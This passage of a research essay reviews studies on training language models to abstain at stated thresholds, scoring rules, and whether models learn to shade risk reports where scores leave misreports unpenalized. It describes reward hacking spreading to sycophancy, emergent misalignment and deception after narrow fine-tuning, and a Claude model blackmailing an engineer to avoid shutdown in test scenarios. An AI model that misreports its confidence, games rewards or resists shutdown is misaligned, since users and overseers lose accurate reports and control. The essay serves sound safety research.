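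Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure in preliminary experiments in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, drawing a threshold at random between 0 and 1 for each, and tested it on a 2024 competition. The model learned to abstain, but the threshold in the prompt hardly affected how often it did. It abstained too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

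Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, held back some thresholds for testing, which neither of the experiments above did. They trained the larger Qwen3-14B on 504 trivia questions at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, using the stated-threshold reward multiplied by 1 − t. In a comparison version, the prompts stated all three thresholds but the reward always used 0.75.

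They also tried leaving the answering model unchanged and training a second copy to estimate whether each proposed answer was correct. Ordinary software then compared that estimate with the threshold to determine whether to show the answer. The table gives the share of the 200 questions answered at each threshold. Thresholds that weren't used in training the answering models are in bold.

| Method | 0.60 | **0.65** | 0.75 | **0.85** | 0.90 | **0.95** |
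|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 78.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| Reward uses the stated threshold | 29.8% | 30.8% | 30.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| Reward always uses 0.75 | 46.3% | 47.3% | 47.5% | 45.3% | 43.7% | 43.0% |
| Separate estimate and software | 45.7% | 42.3% | 33.5% | 18.8% | 10.3% | 1.3% |

Training made the model much more cautious at every threshold, but only slightly more responsive to the threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.95, the share of questions answered fell by 5.3 percentage points with the threshold-based reward and 3.0 without training. The model trained with that reward was still wrong on about a quarter of the questions it answered at 0.95, where answering scores better than abstaining only if fewer than 5% of answers are wrong.

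On a larger set of 2,000 questions, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share answered by 2.0 points with the threshold-based reward and by 2.2 points with the constant one. The constant reward did not train the model to respond to the threshold, so this small response probably came from the model's existing tendency to follow prompts.

On these trivia questions, the separate estimate scored an average of 0.042 points per question across the confidence thresholds 0.65 and 0.85, compared with 0.009 for the model trained on the threshold-based reward. On questions from a different dataset, both lost points on average, so always abstaining would have been better.

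Moon trained OLMo 3 7B by a different method, showing it examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. A calibrated estimate of the model's chance of being correct determined the right decision in each example. The model then answered 31% of new questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9. At the unseen thresholds of 0.6 and 0.75, it answered 4% and 1%, so its answer rate fell as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, as it should. But at 0.3, where it should have answered the most, it answered only 17%. A single training run on Qwen2.5-7B went better, earning a positive score at the unseen threshold of 0.75.

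None of these studies trained a model on a single stated threshold and then asked it to follow a different one. The constant-reward version comes closest because it varied only the prompts.

### Averaging over the thresholds

Wu and colleagues had more success when they removed the threshold from the prompt and trained the model to state a confidence q with each answer. A user with threshold t accepts the answer if q is at least t and otherwise treats it as an abstention. The model's reward is averaged over users with different thresholds.

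The original penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so they rescaled the rewards to 1 for a correct answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a mistake. This doesn't change which action is best. Averaging evenly over thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

q + ∫_q^1 (2t − 1) dt = 2q − q² if the answer is correct, and

−q + ∫_q^1 (2t − 1) dt = −q² if it is wrong.

These scores equal one point if the answer is correct, minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence, as expected when every threshold has equal weight. The model therefore has an incentive to state its actual confidence.

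The extra point matters because the model also chooses the answer. Under the Brier penalty alone, it could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. With the extra point, an honest model's expected score is p², so it scores higher by finding answers that are more likely to be correct. Othman and Sandholm's refund for a successful option has the same effect.

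The table compares the trained model with others on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA. The training included only mathematics, so SimpleQA tests whether the skill transfers. For comparison, the "constant" columns give the Brier score that each model would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | Brier score | Constant | SimpleQA accuracy | Brier score | Constant |
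|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29% | 0.599 | 0.206 | 6% | 0.762 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-4B, averaged thresholds | 40% | 0.161 | 0.239 | 6% | 0.341 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.387 | 0.248 | 55% | 0.436 | 0.248 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.208 | 0.218 | 44% | 0.178 | 0.246 |

On BeyondAIME, the trained model's confidence was clearly informative, while GPT-5's was only slightly better than a constant. Wu and colleagues also measured how much the ratio of correct to wrong answers improves, across all thresholds, when users reject low-confidence answers. On a log scale, the gain was 0.80 for their small model and 0.21 for GPT-5.

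The training transferred only partly to SimpleQA. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can learn calibration separately from factual knowledge, and the training more than halved the Brier score. But the model was right on only 6% of the questions and still stated far too much confidence, so stating 6% confidence on every question would have scored much better. After training, the model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 70% of the time, up from 56%. Users could therefore get some value from its stated confidences by adjusting them to match past accuracy.

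Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, average the original reward without rescaling it and use the result, the Behavioral Alignment Score, to evaluate models. A stated confidence of q scores q if the answer is correct and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. The thresholds are again evenly spread, but the penalty for a mistake is now much larger at high thresholds. In Schervish's representation, the weight is 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at a threshold of 0.5 and 100 at 0.99.

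This penalizes overconfidence much more than underconfidence. If a model assigns its answer a 90% chance of being correct, reporting 99% lowers its expected score by 0.140, while reporting 81% lowers it by only 0.026. The Brier score penalizes both misreports equally.

A model that always states zero confidence scores 0. On SimpleQA, all twelve models in the study scored below 0, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini. On medical exam questions, where the models were right much more often, all twelve had positive scores. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same average calibration error, but Llama scored −2.97 on SimpleQA and Mistral scored −1.26, largely because Llama was more often almost certain of a wrong answer.

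Recalibrating Llama's stated confidence using past questions raised its score from −2.97 to 0.024. A model with Llama's 19% accuracy would score about 0.020 by stating 19% every time. Recalibration removed the harm from overconfidence, but the recalibrated numbers contained almost no information about which answers were correct.

Training with a score that averages over thresholds can also reduce performance at any particular one. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separately trained models with one trained on correctness and a Brier-type score, which answered whenever its stated confidence was above the threshold. The two approaches did equally well when mistakes carried no penalty, but the separately trained models scored higher when mistakes were penalized, especially when the penalty was large. Someone who knows the threshold and expects it to stay the same may therefore still prefer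 a tailored model.

### Why models respond so weakly

Most of the evidence suggests that the models have a usable estimate of whether they are right, so the lack of one is probably not the explanation. Kumaran and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in Gemma 3 that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. Strengthening this pattern reduced abstention to 7.0%, and reversing it raised abstention to 66.5%, so the model was using something like confidence to decide whether to answer.

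Moon also got an estimate from the small open models by asking whether a proposed answer was correct and taking the probability of "yes". After recalibration, software that compared this estimate with the threshold answered 46% of questions at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. When the models made the decision themselves, with the added line about abstaining, they answered 7% to 9% at all three thresholds. The estimate didn't always transfer between datasets. When calibrated on one trivia dataset and used on another with more obscure questions, it scored worse at 0.75 than always abstaining.

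The difficulty may instead lie in comparing the estimate with the stated number. Moon tested this by showing a model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asking whether to give the answer at a stated threshold. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the small models averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, so it could make the comparison to some extent when given both numbers. Yet on ordinary questions, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

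Under-training is a plausible reason why models don't learn to make this comparison. Terven and colleagues describe how the threshold can have no effect on what a model learns under a common training method. The method samples eight responses to a question and reinforces those that earn more than the average of the others. Suppose all eight are answers. At a threshold of 0.6, correct answers earn 0.4 and wrong ones −0.6. At 0.9, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. Every reward falls by 0.3, so the comparisons within the group are unchanged and the model learns the same thing at both thresholds. The threshold affects these comparisons only if the eight responses include both answers and abstentions.

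Training on more thresholds also helped. When Moon trained OLMo 3 on four thresholds instead of two, the model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at the unseen 0.75. Inconsistent decisions fell from 14.6% of questions to 0.1%. The model still failed a test Moon had set in advance, because its decisions at unseen thresholds matched the right threshold no better than a neighbouring one from training. This was a single run, and it also used 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

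The results also depend partly on the wording of the prompt, which often affects models' responses more than the number in it does. After Moon trained OLMo 3 on two thresholds, the model answered 1% of questions at 0.75, but at least 93% when the prompt also asked it to keep the reply to a few words. Kumaran and colleagues found that the prompt they used for GPT-4o produced few abstentions in Gemma 3, so they tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best. Developers who tested only one wording could easily conclude that a model was using the threshold when it was responding to the phrasing.

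These results are not evidence of convenient misreporting. A model that misreported for convenience would distort its reports only where the score could not penalize it, but these models lose points at the threshold stated in the prompt. Their mistakes also don't consistently favour answering or abstaining. GPT-4o never abstained on Mohamadi and colleagues' medical questions, whatever the penalty, but abstained too readily on Kumaran and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, where the prompt described abstaining as asking another model for advice.

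The example that looks most like a misreport comes from DeepSeek-V3 on a school mathematics problem, with a penalty of 5 for a mistake. The model wrote in its reasoning that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong answer. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this kind of behaviour to training that rewards any answer over none. This behaviour could lead a model to misstate its confidence in other settings, but the experiment can't show that because it scored the model's decision and didn't elicit a probability.

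## Whether a habit of misreporting carries over to new decisions

DeepSeek-V3's wrong answer may have come from a habit that earlier training rewarded, even though it now lowered the model's score. A model that learned to shade its risk reports under a decision-tailored score might also shade them for a new decision.

Carry-over is a different problem from reuse. Suppose the manufacturer again offers the remote check that costs 5, so the new threshold is 0.05. With reuse, the operator acts on the 0.01 that the model reported for the inspection. With carry-over, the operator tells the model about the remote check, asks for a new report and penalizes it based on the new decision's costs, but the model still reports 0.01 when it believes the probability is 0.15. Its expected penalty is then 15, compared with 5 for an honest report.

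A model that worked out its best report each time wouldn't carry the misreport over to a new decision. In the earlier example, the operator's preference for low numbers was worth less than 0.002 to the model, and the misreport now lowers its score by 10. Misreporting can carry over only if training leaves the model with a habit that it applies without working out the penalty under the new score.

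### How the habit could form

The argument starts with the free region, where the inspection score is the same for all reports but the operator's ratings give low numbers slightly more reward. This preference matters only if it reaches the training data and is in the same direction most of the time. If an operator likes low numbers but never rates a report, the preference has no effect on the model.

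Training then has to reinforce the low reports, which it can do only if the model sometimes reports less than it believes. If it does, even a tiny side reward may be enough. The training method that Terven and colleagues describe compares several responses to the same question. If every sampled report is below 0.2, they all get the same inspection penalty, so the operator's rating alone determines which ones training reinforces. Some versions also rescale the differences to a standard size, so a consistent side reward of a millionth of a point has as much effect as a much larger one.

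Lovén and colleagues prove a related result for an agent that receives a Brier score plus a reward for winning approval. If the agent's reports scatter symmetrically around a central value, as in a bell curve, gradient-based training won't converge to honest reports, however small the reward for approval is.

The model must also learn a rule that applies beyond the inspection decision. The simplest candidate is "always report 0.01", but training would penalize it on any night when the model believes the risk is 0.35, because skipping that inspection raises the expected loss by 15. If the machine's risk never reaches 0.2, training never penalizes the rule. The table compares three other rules for a model that believes the risk is 0.15.

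| Rule | Report for the inspection | Report for the remote check | Extra expected cost with the remote check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the belief | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Report 0.01 for beliefs below 0.2, otherwise 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Report 0.01 for beliefs below the current threshold, otherwise the threshold | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |

The two dishonest rules produce the same report on every night of inspection training, so adding more such nights cannot favor one over the other. Which one the model learns may depend on which is easier to represent, or on whether the training prompts ever mentioned a different threshold. Only the rule tied to 0.2 would lead to reports that the new score penalizes. A broader habit, such as giving whatever answer will reassure the reader, could also affect reports about other machines or subjects.

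Finally, the new decision has to come up before developers retrain the model on it. The new score discourages shading only if someone uses it for training. If the operator files the bills without using them to retrain the model, the model will keep reporting 0.01, and the operator will keep losing 10 in expectation on each night with a 15% risk.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

The inspection score creates no incentive of its own below 0.2, so the argument depends on a side reward that may be absent or inconsistent, or may favour honesty.

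Earlier training may also keep the model honest. When developers train on human ratings, they often add a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. Inside a free region, this penalty works as a small reward for reporting whatever the original model would have reported. If the original model was honest and the penalty is stronger than the side reward, the model should keep most of its habit of honest reporting.

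A capable model might instead learn exactly where shading goes unpenalized, which is the last rule in the table. It would stop reporting 0.01 for a belief of 0.15 once it knew the threshold was 0.05. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives this idea some support. In its experiment, language models chose among reports that gave the factors behind an answer truthfully, suppressed them or inflated them. Suppression had the highest expected payoff under one audit policy, and the truth had the highest under another. When the models were shown each option's expected payoff, they switched between the two almost every time. When they had only a description of the policy and had to work out the best option themselves, they chose the truthful report much less often.

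An operator who describes the remote check to the model gives it the second kind of information, so the model may well fail to adapt. Models in the abstention experiments also responded only weakly to stated thresholds, which suggests the same. But the models in the audit experiment were only prompted, and training on many different thresholds might teach a model to adapt.

Precise shading would prevent carry-over but would not make the model honest. The model would report 0.05 for beliefs of both 0.15 and 0.95, and anyone who reused those reports for a third decision could lose a lot of money.

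Retraining on the new decision is probably the best protection. The new score adds 10 to the expected penalty for a misreport that previously went unpenalized, a much stronger incentive than the side reward that created the habit. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, show that such repairs have become practical. In their study, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised extra training to correct ten known failures in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the improvements held up on a separate benchmark and on larger models. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours.

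However, these agents had public benchmarks that measured each failure. The inspection score can't measure a misreport in its own free region, so developers would first have to suspect the problem and find another way to measure it. Retraining on the remote check's bill would also fix only part of the habit. A model that believes 0.15 would learn to report at least 0.05, but it could still report exactly 0.05. Given that report, a user with a threshold of 0.10 and a loss of 100 would skip protection and lose 5 more in expectation than with protection.

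### Narrow training that spread

The best-known evidence that a narrow habit can spread comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained the finished model further, on examples of insecure code. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, including answers about killing people and taking over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the most-quoted figure, about 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they gave interesting results. On the 48 questions Betley and colleagues had registered in advance, the figure was 6%.

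Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a larger set of questions and confirmed the effect. Misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their own test and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. They suggest deception rose the most because writing insecure code without mentioning the flaws is a bit like deceiving someone. If so, the result is more relevant to shading, since a model that reports 0.01 also withholds information from its user.

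In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing for misreporting, because they check whether models contradict their own beliefs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on correct or incorrect answers about code, mathematics or medicine, then tested it on the MASK benchmark. MASK uses a neutral question to elicit a model's belief, and a separate prompt to pressure the model to say something else. In one example, the model has information that a product is under investigation for harmful substances, and a customer asks whether the product is healthy.

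On one part of the MASK benchmark, models trained on wrong mathematics scored 34.3 for honesty, compared with 56.9 for models trained on correct mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1. On another part, training on insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it. Results on a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, were also mixed. The table shows the percentage of deceptive responses, which was 26.9% before any fine-tuning.

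| Training subject | Correct answers | Subtly wrong answers | Severely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| Mathematics | 24.0 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Medicine | 22.2 | 29.4 | 34.5 |

Training on wrong medical answers had the clearest effect on deception. The models trained on severely insecure code were no more deceptive than the original model, and training on subtly wrong mathematics made almost no difference. The benchmark is small, so differences of a few points may be noise.

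Another of Hu and colleagues' experiments is more like the operator's ratings. Simulated users talked to an assistant model, and the researchers trained the model on the resulting conversations and feedback. When 10% of the users were biased, the model became significantly less honest. But these users steered the conversations in unethical directions, which is a much less subtle influence than a slight preference for 0.01 over 0.15.

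Honesty doesn't always fall as much as other kinds of good behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, but lowered its MASK honesty score only from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then took a pattern of internal activity that they had linked to honesty in the original model and added it to the fine-tuned model's activity. This raised the honesty score to 79.4%, so the fine-tuned model still distinguished internally between honest and dishonest answers.

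Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success, can also spread. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. An operator who rewards reassuring numbers is encouraging something like sycophancy, so this is some evidence that a habit of misreporting could spread beyond risk reports.

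*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that learned to cheat in a small test environment also cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and, less often, on harder problems from LeetCode. During training, the cheating began at about the time the models' true performance stopped improving or started to fall. Something similar could happen in a free region. Once the model makes the right inspection decisions, its inspection score can't improve, so further training can increase only the side reward.

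None of these experiments tests whether a habit persists when the scoring penalizes it. The tests either left the answers unscored or gave the models another opportunity to cheat. Most of the training examples were also harmful in themselves, whereas reporting 0.01 instead of 0.15 still leads the operator to the right inspection decision. A model might therefore be less likely to generalize from this kind of misreporting to other kinds of dishonesty.

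It's also unclear how much of this behaviour is misreporting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's actions, not its beliefs, and may teach a simple reflex instead of strategic deception. A reflex of printing 0.01 would still cost the operator money, but it would be weak evidence that models learn to deceive. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates of emergent misalignment change substantially with the judge and the cutoff, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It's still an open question why the effects of narrow training spread at all.

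### Narrow training that stayed narrow

In many models, the effects of the insecure-code training hardly spread. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and copies of them on secure code for comparison, running each experiment twice. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned than their comparison copies both times. Three did so once, and seven never did. The two models affected both times each had more than 200 billion parameters, so the result is less reassuring for large models than for small ones.

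Even in the affected models, the misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of each model during training and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than its comparison copy. In five of the seven affected runs, that version had already learned at least 90% of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of it after 8 of the 40 training steps, before its behaviour on other questions got worse.

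For the machine model, this suggests stopping training soon after the inspection score stops improving, before the side reward has had much time to affect the model. But Schreiber and Goldstein chose their stopping point by testing for misalignment, and a developer who looked only at the inspection score would have to guess when to stop. They also found that misalignment was harder to separate from the task when the training subject was closer to the behaviour they tested, as with medical answers and general truthfulness. Reporting a machine's risk for an inspection is even more similar to reporting it for a remote check.

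Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, are less optimistic about adjusting the training. They tried different learning schedules for one narrow task, and none of the strong runs stayed better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. They could also predict some of a model's later answers from its internal activity before the narrow training, so how a habit spreads seems to depend partly on what the model learned earlier.

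Developers can also change the training examples. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. The operator's developers could add a line to the training prompts saying that this operator likes low numbers, then leave it out after training. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the technique reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but that targeted prompts could still bring much of the behaviour back.

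Good behaviour can also fail to carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional test scenarios, where it sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training it first on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this text reduced it to about 1%.

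They matched that last result with about a twenty-eighth as much text of a different kind, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas. This model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training directly on scenarios like the test had improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) likewise reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

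These findings make carry-over seem less likely, since a model that learns to misreport inspections might misreport only those. But they also weaken the case for retraining as a remedy. If the effects of honesty training are also narrow, retraining the model on the remote check may correct those reports and leave it just as likely to misreport for the next decision. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it, and a model that earns approval for low numbers is in a mild version of such an environment.

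### When rewarding true answers produces honest ones

Developers usually can't see what a model believes, so they can't reward honesty directly. They can instead reward answers that turn out to be true and hope that this produces an honest model. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) work out when this succeeds. They call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it is the agent's own best guess.

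One example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly call a player offside and the referee repeats the call, the referee is honest but not truthful. Suppose a perfect video review checks every decision, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. The referee's best policy is always to make the call that seems most likely to be right, so rewarding truth also rewards honesty, even when the honest call is wrong. This can still work if the review makes mistakes, provided they are random and the referee can't predict them.

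If the reviewer's mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can learn, rewarding answers the reviewer marks correct no longer rewards honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent that can perform optimally under any change in its environment then becomes an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the reviewer will accept, regardless of what the agent believes.

Their main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose engineers correctly label every program in a training set as working or faulty. A model could learn to report whether a program works, or to report what the engineers would say about it. Both policies score perfectly in training, but they give different answers about a program with a fault too subtle for the engineers to find. If the training method doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another,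 it may produce the evaluation simulator, which reports what the engineers would say.

These results concern single best guesses, such as "the sun was shining", not probabilities, so they don't apply directly to the machine model. But the inspection score creates a similar ambiguity even more easily. The two policies in the programming example give identical answers throughout training, while under the inspection score an honest model and one that shades its reports can give different answers every night and still get identical scores. The operator's ratings add something like a predictable mistake, because a rater who prefers 0.01 to an honest 0.15 makes an error that the model can learn.

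Friedl and colleagues also distinguish their problem from the one that scoring rules solve. A strictly proper score gives a forecaster a reason to be honest in the situations where the score applies. A language model in everyday use often gets no score, so its honesty depends on what it learned in training. Even a model trained only on the Brier score could therefore become dishonest in a new situation, though it would have had an incentive to be honest during training.

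The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but doesn't show that it is likely. It assumes that training doesn't favour any agent over others that are equally capable. Real training may favour simple rules or existing habits, and honesty could be one of those. The theorem also covers only training based on a model's behaviour, so methods that use a model's internal activity might do better.

### The missing experiment

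No published experiment appears to have tested carry-over directly, by training a model on a one-threshold score with a side reward and then changing the threshold. The closest is by Lovén and colleagues, who tested 540 combinations of settings on language models. They combined a proper score for stated confidence with a reward for winning approval, and the results strongly confirmed their five predictions about the conflict between the two. They repeated the experiment successfully on two more families of open models.

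However, their method generated several responses and chose the one with the highest combined reward, without training the model on the chosen response. So it can show that a side reward favours inflated reports, but not that a model would keep inflating them after the reward changed. The score also penalized every misreport, so the experiment had no free region.

A direct test could use simulated machines whose true risks the researchers know. They would train some copies of a model on the inspection score alone and others on the same score plus a small bonus for reporting low numbers. Then they would describe the remote check, including its cost, and ask every copy for new reports without further training. They would also need to confirm that the copies could still distinguish a 15% risk from a 1% risk, for example by offering them bets at different odds, because a false report from a model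 that had lost this ability would be an error rather than a misreport.

If the copies trained with the bonus reported 0.01 for a 15% risk while the others reported about 0.15, the shading would have carried over. If the bonus-trained copies' reports instead clustered at 0.05, those copies would have learned to shade only as far as the current decision allows.

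## Scores that keep reports honest for decisions not yet known

Until someone runs that experiment, the safest course is to leave no free region, and the simplest way to do that is to add a strictly proper score to the tailored one.

### How much weight to add

Suppose the machine's operator scores the model by the inspection penalty plus a multiple of the Brier score that is large enough to limit the effect of the side reward. A side reward with slope b′ shifts the report by about b′/w, where w is the threshold weight near the belief. If the side reward falls by 0.01 as the report rises from 0 to 1, keeping the shift to 0.02 takes a weight of 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. The Brier score has a weight of 2, so a quarter of it is enough. The model then reports 0.13 when its belief is 0.15.

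A quarter of a Brier point is tiny compared with inspection costs of 20 and 100, but it only has to outweigh the side reward. Merkle and Steyvers suggest setting a cutoff between scores that are strictly proper in practice and scores that are strictly proper only in theory. The formula gives one way to choose that cutoff if the operator knows roughly how steep the side reward is.

The formula also assumes that the side reward changes gradually. Suppose the operator's screen shows a green light for any report below 0.1, and the light is worth 0.01 to the model. With a quarter of the Brier score, lowering a report from 0.15 to just under 0.1 worsens the expected score by only 0.0006, so the model reports just under 0.1 for every belief from 0.1 to 0.2. To limit the shift to 0.02, a misreport of that size must worsen the expected score by at least 0.01. That takes 25 times the Brier score, or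 a weight of 50, which is a hundred times the weight needed for the gradual side reward.

### What a small excess penalty guarantees

A limit on the Brier penalty for misreporting also limits what any future user can lose. A user who stands to lose L has a regret of L|p − s| if their threshold s lies between the belief p and the report q, so the regret is never more than L|p − q|. Over many forecasts,

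average regret ≤ L × average |p − q| ≤ L × √(average (p − q)²).

The second step holds because the average size of a set of numbers never exceeds the square root of their average square. Since (p − q)² is the excess Brier penalty, the average regret at any threshold is at most L times the square root of the average excess. With an average excess of 0.0004 and L = 100, the average regret is at most 2 per case. The bound still holds if the threshold differs from case to case, as long as no user has more than L at stake.

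A steady shift of 0.02 comes close to this limit. If the model reports 0.13 for a belief of 0.15, a user with a threshold just above 0.13 loses almost 2 each time. The model would have the same average excess if it reported 0.01 instead of 0.15 on one night in 49 and reported honestly on the rest. A user with a threshold just above 0.01 would then lose almost 14 on that night, but less than 0.3 per night on average.

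The bound covers misreports but not errors in belief. If the true risk is 0.15 but the model believes it is 0.01, reporting 0.01 carries no excess penalty by the model's own estimate, yet a user with a threshold of 0.05 still loses 10. The same inequality holds with the true risk in place of the belief, but a Brier score doesn't isolate the gap between report and truth, because it also includes the uncertainty of the event itself.

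### Hidden and random thresholds

The operator could instead make the scoring threshold unpredictable. Suppose that on one night in 200, chosen at random after the model reports, the operator replaces the real threshold with one drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The model's penalty is then the amount that a user with that threshold and a loss of 100 would have paid.

Averaging scores averages their weights. If a spike of weight 100 is placed at a threshold drawn uniformly at random, and this is done one time in 200, it adds an expected weight of 100/200 = 0.5 at every threshold. This random audit has the same expected effect as adding a quarter of the Brier score. The Brier version gives a steadier training signal because it applies the average penalty over all possible draws every night. Wu, Liu and colleagues used the same averaging when they trained a language model to state its confidence.

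Hidden thresholds fail if the model can tell which decision is coming. If audits happen only on Fridays, the model has a reason to be honest only on Fridays. A prompt that mentions an inspection could reveal as much. Even a good guess weakens the method. If a model is 99.9% sure that the threshold is 0.2 and considers all others equally likely, the weight elsewhere is only 0.1. The gradual side reward then shifts its report by 0.1, from 0.15 to 0.05. Drawing the threshold from a short list also leaves free regions between the listed thresholds.

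### Decision calibration

Mixed scores and random thresholds reduce the model's incentive to misreport. Another approach compares the finished forecasts with outcomes and gives a guarantee to users who trust the forecasts. This doesn't require knowing what the model believes.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, consider a company that sells one disease-prediction model to many hospitals with different treatments. They call the model decision calibrated for a set of users if each user's average loss can be calculated correctly from its forecasts alone, both under that user's own best decision rule and under the best rule of any other user in the set. Each user can then budget accurately for its losses, and none would do better on average by adopting another user's rule.

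Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, use a slightly stronger version that is easier to check. For each action, they take the cases where the forecast recommends it and require the average forecast in those cases to match how often the event happened.

Suppose again that the machine's risk is 1% on half of all nights and 15% on the other half. A model that reports 0.01 every night doesn't pass this test, because the machine fails on 8% of those nights. The test catches a misreport that the inspection score can't penalize. But it checks only the average, so several very different sets of reports pass. The table shows how these reports affect a user of the remote check, which costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100.

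| Report on 1% nights | Report on 15% nights | Average cost if the user trusts each report | Average cost if the user reads every report as 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | 10 | 5 |

Kiyani and colleagues work out what a cautious user should do when the forecasts have passed only some tests. The user considers every pattern of true risks that would pass those tests and picks the decision rule with the best worst-case result. If the forecasts have passed only the inspection test, the remote-check user should treat every report below 0.2 as 0.08. This costs 2 more per night than trusting the reports if they are honest, but 5 less if they are the wrong way round.

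If the forecasts have also passed the test for the remote check, the cautious user should trust them. The reversed reports would not pass that test, because the machine fails on 15% of the nights reported as 0.01. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for any list of decisions, a cautious user should trust forecasts that have passed the tests for those decisions, as long as users care only about average results and have finitely many actions. The guarantee doesn't cover decisions outside the list.

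They also compared the cautious rule with trusting the forecast on two datasets, using models that had passed a much weaker test. For choosing staffing levels at a bike-sharing service, the cautious rule had an average utility of 0.463 on ordinary data, compared with 0.474 for trusting the forecast. On data constructed to be as bad as possible for a user who trusts the forecast, the cautious rule had 0.412, compared with 0.393. Results for housing investments were similar, so caution loses little utility on ordinary data but also gains little in the worst case.

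Zhao and colleagues extend the guarantee from a list of decisions to every decision with at most K actions. For a yes/no event, covering every two-action decision amounts to full calibration, because if the average is right above every threshold, it is also right between any two thresholds, however close. The method saves more data when there are many possible outcomes, since full calibration can then require an amount that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, while decision calibration needs only a polynomial amount.

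Their algorithm repeatedly finds the group of forecasts with the worst average error and corrects it, without increasing the squared error. They tested it on a model that classified skin lesions into seven types. In one example, a hospital that trusted the original model would have had much larger losses than the forecasts implied. After recalibration, the expected and actual losses nearly matched. The decisions improved only slightly, and the benefits were smaller for an image classifier with 1,000 classes.

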